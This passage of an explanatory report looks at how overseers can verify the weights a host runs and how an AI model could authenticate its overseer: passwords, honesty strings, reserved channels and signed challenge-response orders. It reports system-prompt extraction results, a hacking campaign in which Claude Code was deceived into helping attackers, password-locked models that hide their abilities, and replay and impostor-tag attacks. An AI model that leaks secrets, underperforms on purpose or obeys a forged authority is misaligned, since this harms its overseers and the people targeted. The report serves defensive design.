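| FlashProve | Serve a whole-number model and prove answers | A proof that hides the weights | The cryptography and the checking program |

For an open-weight model, re-running a sample of real answers is probably most practical, because it takes little compute and no special hardware. For a closed model, attestation requires much less compute from the host than a zero-knowledge proof. A proof makes more sense when the overseer suspects that the host could tamper with the hardware.

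The two re-running methods and the sampled audits give statistical evidence that the named weights ran, while attestation and full proofs give stronger evidence if their assumptions hold. None of these methods shows that the weights are safe, because a backdoor planted before approval would already be in the file whose hash the overseer recorded.

A host can also run the correct weights with the wrong instructions, as in the Grok incidents. The overseer should therefore record the approved system prompt and sampling settings along with the weight hash, and require the host's evidence to cover all three.

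## Secrets that let a model recognise its overseer

An overseer can use attestation and proofs to check which weights are answering, but a model has no comparable way to check who sent it a message. Anyone who can send it text can claim to be its developer.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers convinced Claude Code that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Claude Code then carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, which targeted about 30 technology companies, banks and government agencies. But a model that trusted nobody might ignore a genuine order from its overseer to stop.

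Promises to a model raise the same difficulty. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a plan for deals with AI models whose goals differ from ours. The models would agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would compensate them later if they kept the agreement. The promise must be credible enough to change how the model behaves. This is hard to achieve because developers routinely test models on invented situations, and a fake offer can look exactly like a real one.

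### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should normally presume that Anthropic is not taking part in the conversation, and should distrust anyone who claims without proof to speak for the company. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from Anthropic, Claude should normally trust that text only as much as it trusts the user.

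Claude can be less wary of text that asks for more caution. If a business allows Claude to swear, but a user's message includes a note, supposedly from the business, forbidding it, Claude can simply stop swearing, because it would do so if the user asked.

A short calculation shows why the two kinds of request need different amounts of proof. Let p be the probability that an order is genuine, B the benefit of obeying a genuine order, and C the harm of obeying a fake one. Obeying does more good than harm on average if pB > (1 − p)C, which means

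p > C / (B + C).

If ignoring a real order to stop would be 99 times as bad as obeying a fake one, the model should stop when p, the probability that the order is real, is above 1%. If an order would switch off a safeguard, and obeying a fake one would be 99 times as bad as ignoring a real one, the model should obey only when p is above 99%.

Anthropic wants Claude to comply with requests to pause that genuinely come from the company, and says stopping will rarely cause harm. But it warns that abandoning a task midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. An impostor who can halt an agent could exploit this by choosing when to do so.

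The constitution also covers cases where Claude's weights are stolen or insiders bypass Anthropic's official decision-making. Claude should then stop treating the people instructing it as legitimate. Theft is hard for Claude to detect, because a thief can give a stolen copy exactly the text that a genuine deployment would receive. Anthropic describes verification tools as still to be developed, and hopes eventually to establish "trusted communication in both directions".

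### A password in the system prompt

The easiest secret to set up is a password in the system prompt, with an instruction to trust anyone who gives it. A random code of 16 letters and digits has 62¹⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸ possible values, so nobody will guess it, but an attacker can try to talk the model into revealing it.

Serpa and colleagues tested this on 363 models from OpenRouter's catalogue. They put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and ordered the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in an answer.

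The code leaked from 296 of the 363 models (82%). The researchers discarded 17 of the other 67 and still listed 50 as pending, so none of the 67 has been shown to be secure. The code also leaked from four models released after the researchers had fixed their list. Of these 300 leaks, 170 involved switching to a language other than English, most often French.

The study counted a model as leaking the code if it did so even once, so the results don't show how often a model would leak it. But a single leak of a password that authenticates an overseer is enough to let an impostor in. The code also had no stated purpose, and models might guard something labelled as a bank password more or less carefully.

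Serpa and colleagues cite a study that found 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues collected 279,000 attack prompts from a public game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. They found that defensive instructions in a system prompt can make a model less useful to ordinary users, even when it doesn't refuse their requests.

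### A phrase learned in training

A developer can instead train the model to respond to a phrase, so the phrase doesn't need to be included in the model's instructions. Planted pairs show that a model can learn a fixed reply to a secret question, and password-locked models show that a phrase can also control much broader behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to use their full abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

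"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" describes models trained to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contains a password. The models were built to study whether developers could uncover hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the abilities without the password. Training can therefore make a phrase unlock a model's abilities, but this offers little protection against someone who can train the model further.

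In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that a company choose an "honesty string" and commit to telling its models only the truth whenever that string is present, except in the raw text used for pre-training. The company would also commit never to deceive a model about which string is the real one. It could still test models on invented situations by leaving the string out.

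The string can be public. Finnveden suggests announcing it so that future models learn about it from discussion in their training data. The company's software would remove the string from ordinary users' messages and let it through only for statements that someone had checked. Users who wanted to prove their honesty to a model could use the string if they agreed to have their requests audited.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the idea into rules a company could adopt. It replaces the string with a pair of tags, so the promise covers only the statement between them. Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter.

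An impostor might try a nearly identical tag, with different spacing or capitalization. Forethought therefore wants companies to train models to tell the real tags from close imitations, and to filter out the imitations as well. A company could also give the tags their own token, which its software could then block.

Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them gives models more evidence that the policy is real, but also helps anyone who finds a way around the filter.

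Even a perfect honesty string would only show a model that a statement, such as "we will keep a copy of your weights", is honest. To decide whether to obey an order, the model needs evidence that the sender has the authority to give it.

### Objections to the honesty string

One reader of the LessWrong version of *Being honest with AIs* objected that a single defector would ruin the scheme, and that millions of people would be tempted to lie with the string. Finnveden replied that the filter would stop most of them. That is a good answer when people can reach a model only through its developer, but it fails for an open-weight model or a stolen copy, because whoever runs the model also controls the filter. Forethought accepts this limit and says that developers should train models to know when enforcement is weak.

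Another reader argued that honesty isn't enough without a penalty for breaking a promise. Someone who trusts a friend's word on small matters would still want an enforceable contract before lending that friend a million dollars. A company risks its reputation if it breaks a public commitment to a model, but the model couldn't take the company to court.

A third reader doubted that a model could meaningfully agree to a deal, because its developer chooses the training data and can restart training until the developer gets the result it wants. The reader suggested that technically skilled groups that don't build models could act as neutral arbiters. Then at least someone other than the party making the promise would be vouching for it.

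The string also interferes with testing. A model that knows about it could ask for it whenever an offer looked suspicious, and a tester who couldn't supply it might reveal the test. Forethought tries to limit this by reserving the tags for rare occasions and telling models that a missing tag is not a significant sign of deception.

Some models need testing against every possible input, including lies marked with the string. Finnveden would allow such lies only if the developer had trained or prompted the model to expect them. The developer would therefore have to choose between testing a model this thoroughly and being able to use the string with it.

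Finnveden's fallback is a promise from the company. If a model was deceived into helping people against its own interests, the company would later try to compensate it, using saved weights and records. The model would then have less need to check each offer, but it would still have to believe the promise.

Researchers' past conduct may affect whether models believe such promises. In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal if it would reveal that its goals differed from Anthropic's, and the main commitments to Claude were kept. But the original prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Finnveden recommends that similar offers include a warning that other information may be false and a guarantee of the specific commitments.

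### A channel marked by software

Filtering works better if the surrounding software also keeps the overseer's messages separate. Chat systems already label each message by its source, such as system, user or tool. A developer could reserve another label for the overseer and prevent everyone else from using it.

The model still receives all these messages as one sequence of tokens. Serpa and colleagues describe the labels as conventions that a model has to learn to respect. They cite research that found models can judge who wrote a text by how it sounds instead of by its label. A user who writes in the style of an official notice might therefore get some of the trust meant for the overseer's channel without having access to it.

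Whoever controls the software can also put anything in that channel. In the Grok incidents, the unapproved instructions were in the system prompt, where legitimate instructions normally go.

### Signed instructions

Passwords, honesty strings and channel labels don't change from message to message. Someone who sees a secret phrase once, perhaps in a log, can therefore carry out a replay attack by attaching it to a message of their own.

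An overseer can make a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature depends on the message, so changing one word makes it invalid. But a signature on the message alone doesn't stop someone from resending the whole message. Suppose the overseer signs "resume the database migration" on Monday and orders another pause on Wednesday. An intruder who saved Monday's message could send it on Thursday, and the signature would still be valid.

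The remedy is the fresh random number used in challenge-response authentication. Software next to the model issues a new value r, and the overseer returns

σ = Sign(private key, r ‖ d ‖ m),

where m is the order, d identifies the copy of the model that should receive it, and ‖ means joining the pieces together. The software checks σ against the public key and the value it has just issued. Monday's signature fails on Thursday because r has changed, and it fails on any other copy because d is different. Relaying doesn't help the intruder either, since the overseer signs only orders it means to give.

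The model shouldn't choose r itself. Models' random choices are heavily biased, as Bruckner's one-word questions showed, so values of r could repeat, letting an intruder reuse old signatures.

In an emergency, the overseer may need to stop thousands of copies of the model without waiting for a random value from each. It could instead sign one order containing a serial number and an expiry time. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer on cryptography, describes a similar method in Privacy Pass, a system of tokens for websites. The website checks a token's signature, confirms in a database that its serial number is new, and then records the number. Each copy would need such a database and a clock that an intruder couldn't set back.

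A signature on a promise would also let an outside arbiter confirm who made it, though it wouldn't make the promise true.

### Who runs the check

Checking a signature requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers. Finnveden knows of no scheme that would let a language model do this within a forward pass, the calculation that produces each token. The model would have to call an outside tool and read the result. Forethought notes the same problem with publishing a hash of the honesty tags, since the model would need a tool to check the hash and the developer could fake that tool's output.

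A dishonest host can deceive the model without the private key. It can replace the signature-checking tool with one that always reports a valid signature, or give the tool a different public key. A model that had memorised the right public key in training and could check the signature in its written reasoning would be harder to fool, but the host could edit the reasoning or the weights. Keeping the key in secure hardware doesn't solve this, because the model still receives the result as text from the host.

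The model therefore has to trust whoever runs the check. Finnveden guesses that protecting the tool would be about as hard as filtering the honesty string. If so, a signature would add little protection against a dishonest insider. The signature would still help when the host is honest and the impersonation comes from a user, a hacked account or a malicious document.

The overseer can avoid the problem for emergency orders by not relying on the model's judgement. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to enforce critical behaviour outside the model, with fixed checks in ordinary software. If software verifies a signed stop order and cuts off the model's tools or shuts down its server, the order works whether or not the model recognises it as genuine.

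A promise can work only if the model believes it. Finnveden hopes that future models will recognise years of public discussion in their training data as too extensive to fake. A company could also let a model search the internet for evidence of the company's commitments. Even then, a determined attacker could pause the model after each search and show it fake pages written to match the query.
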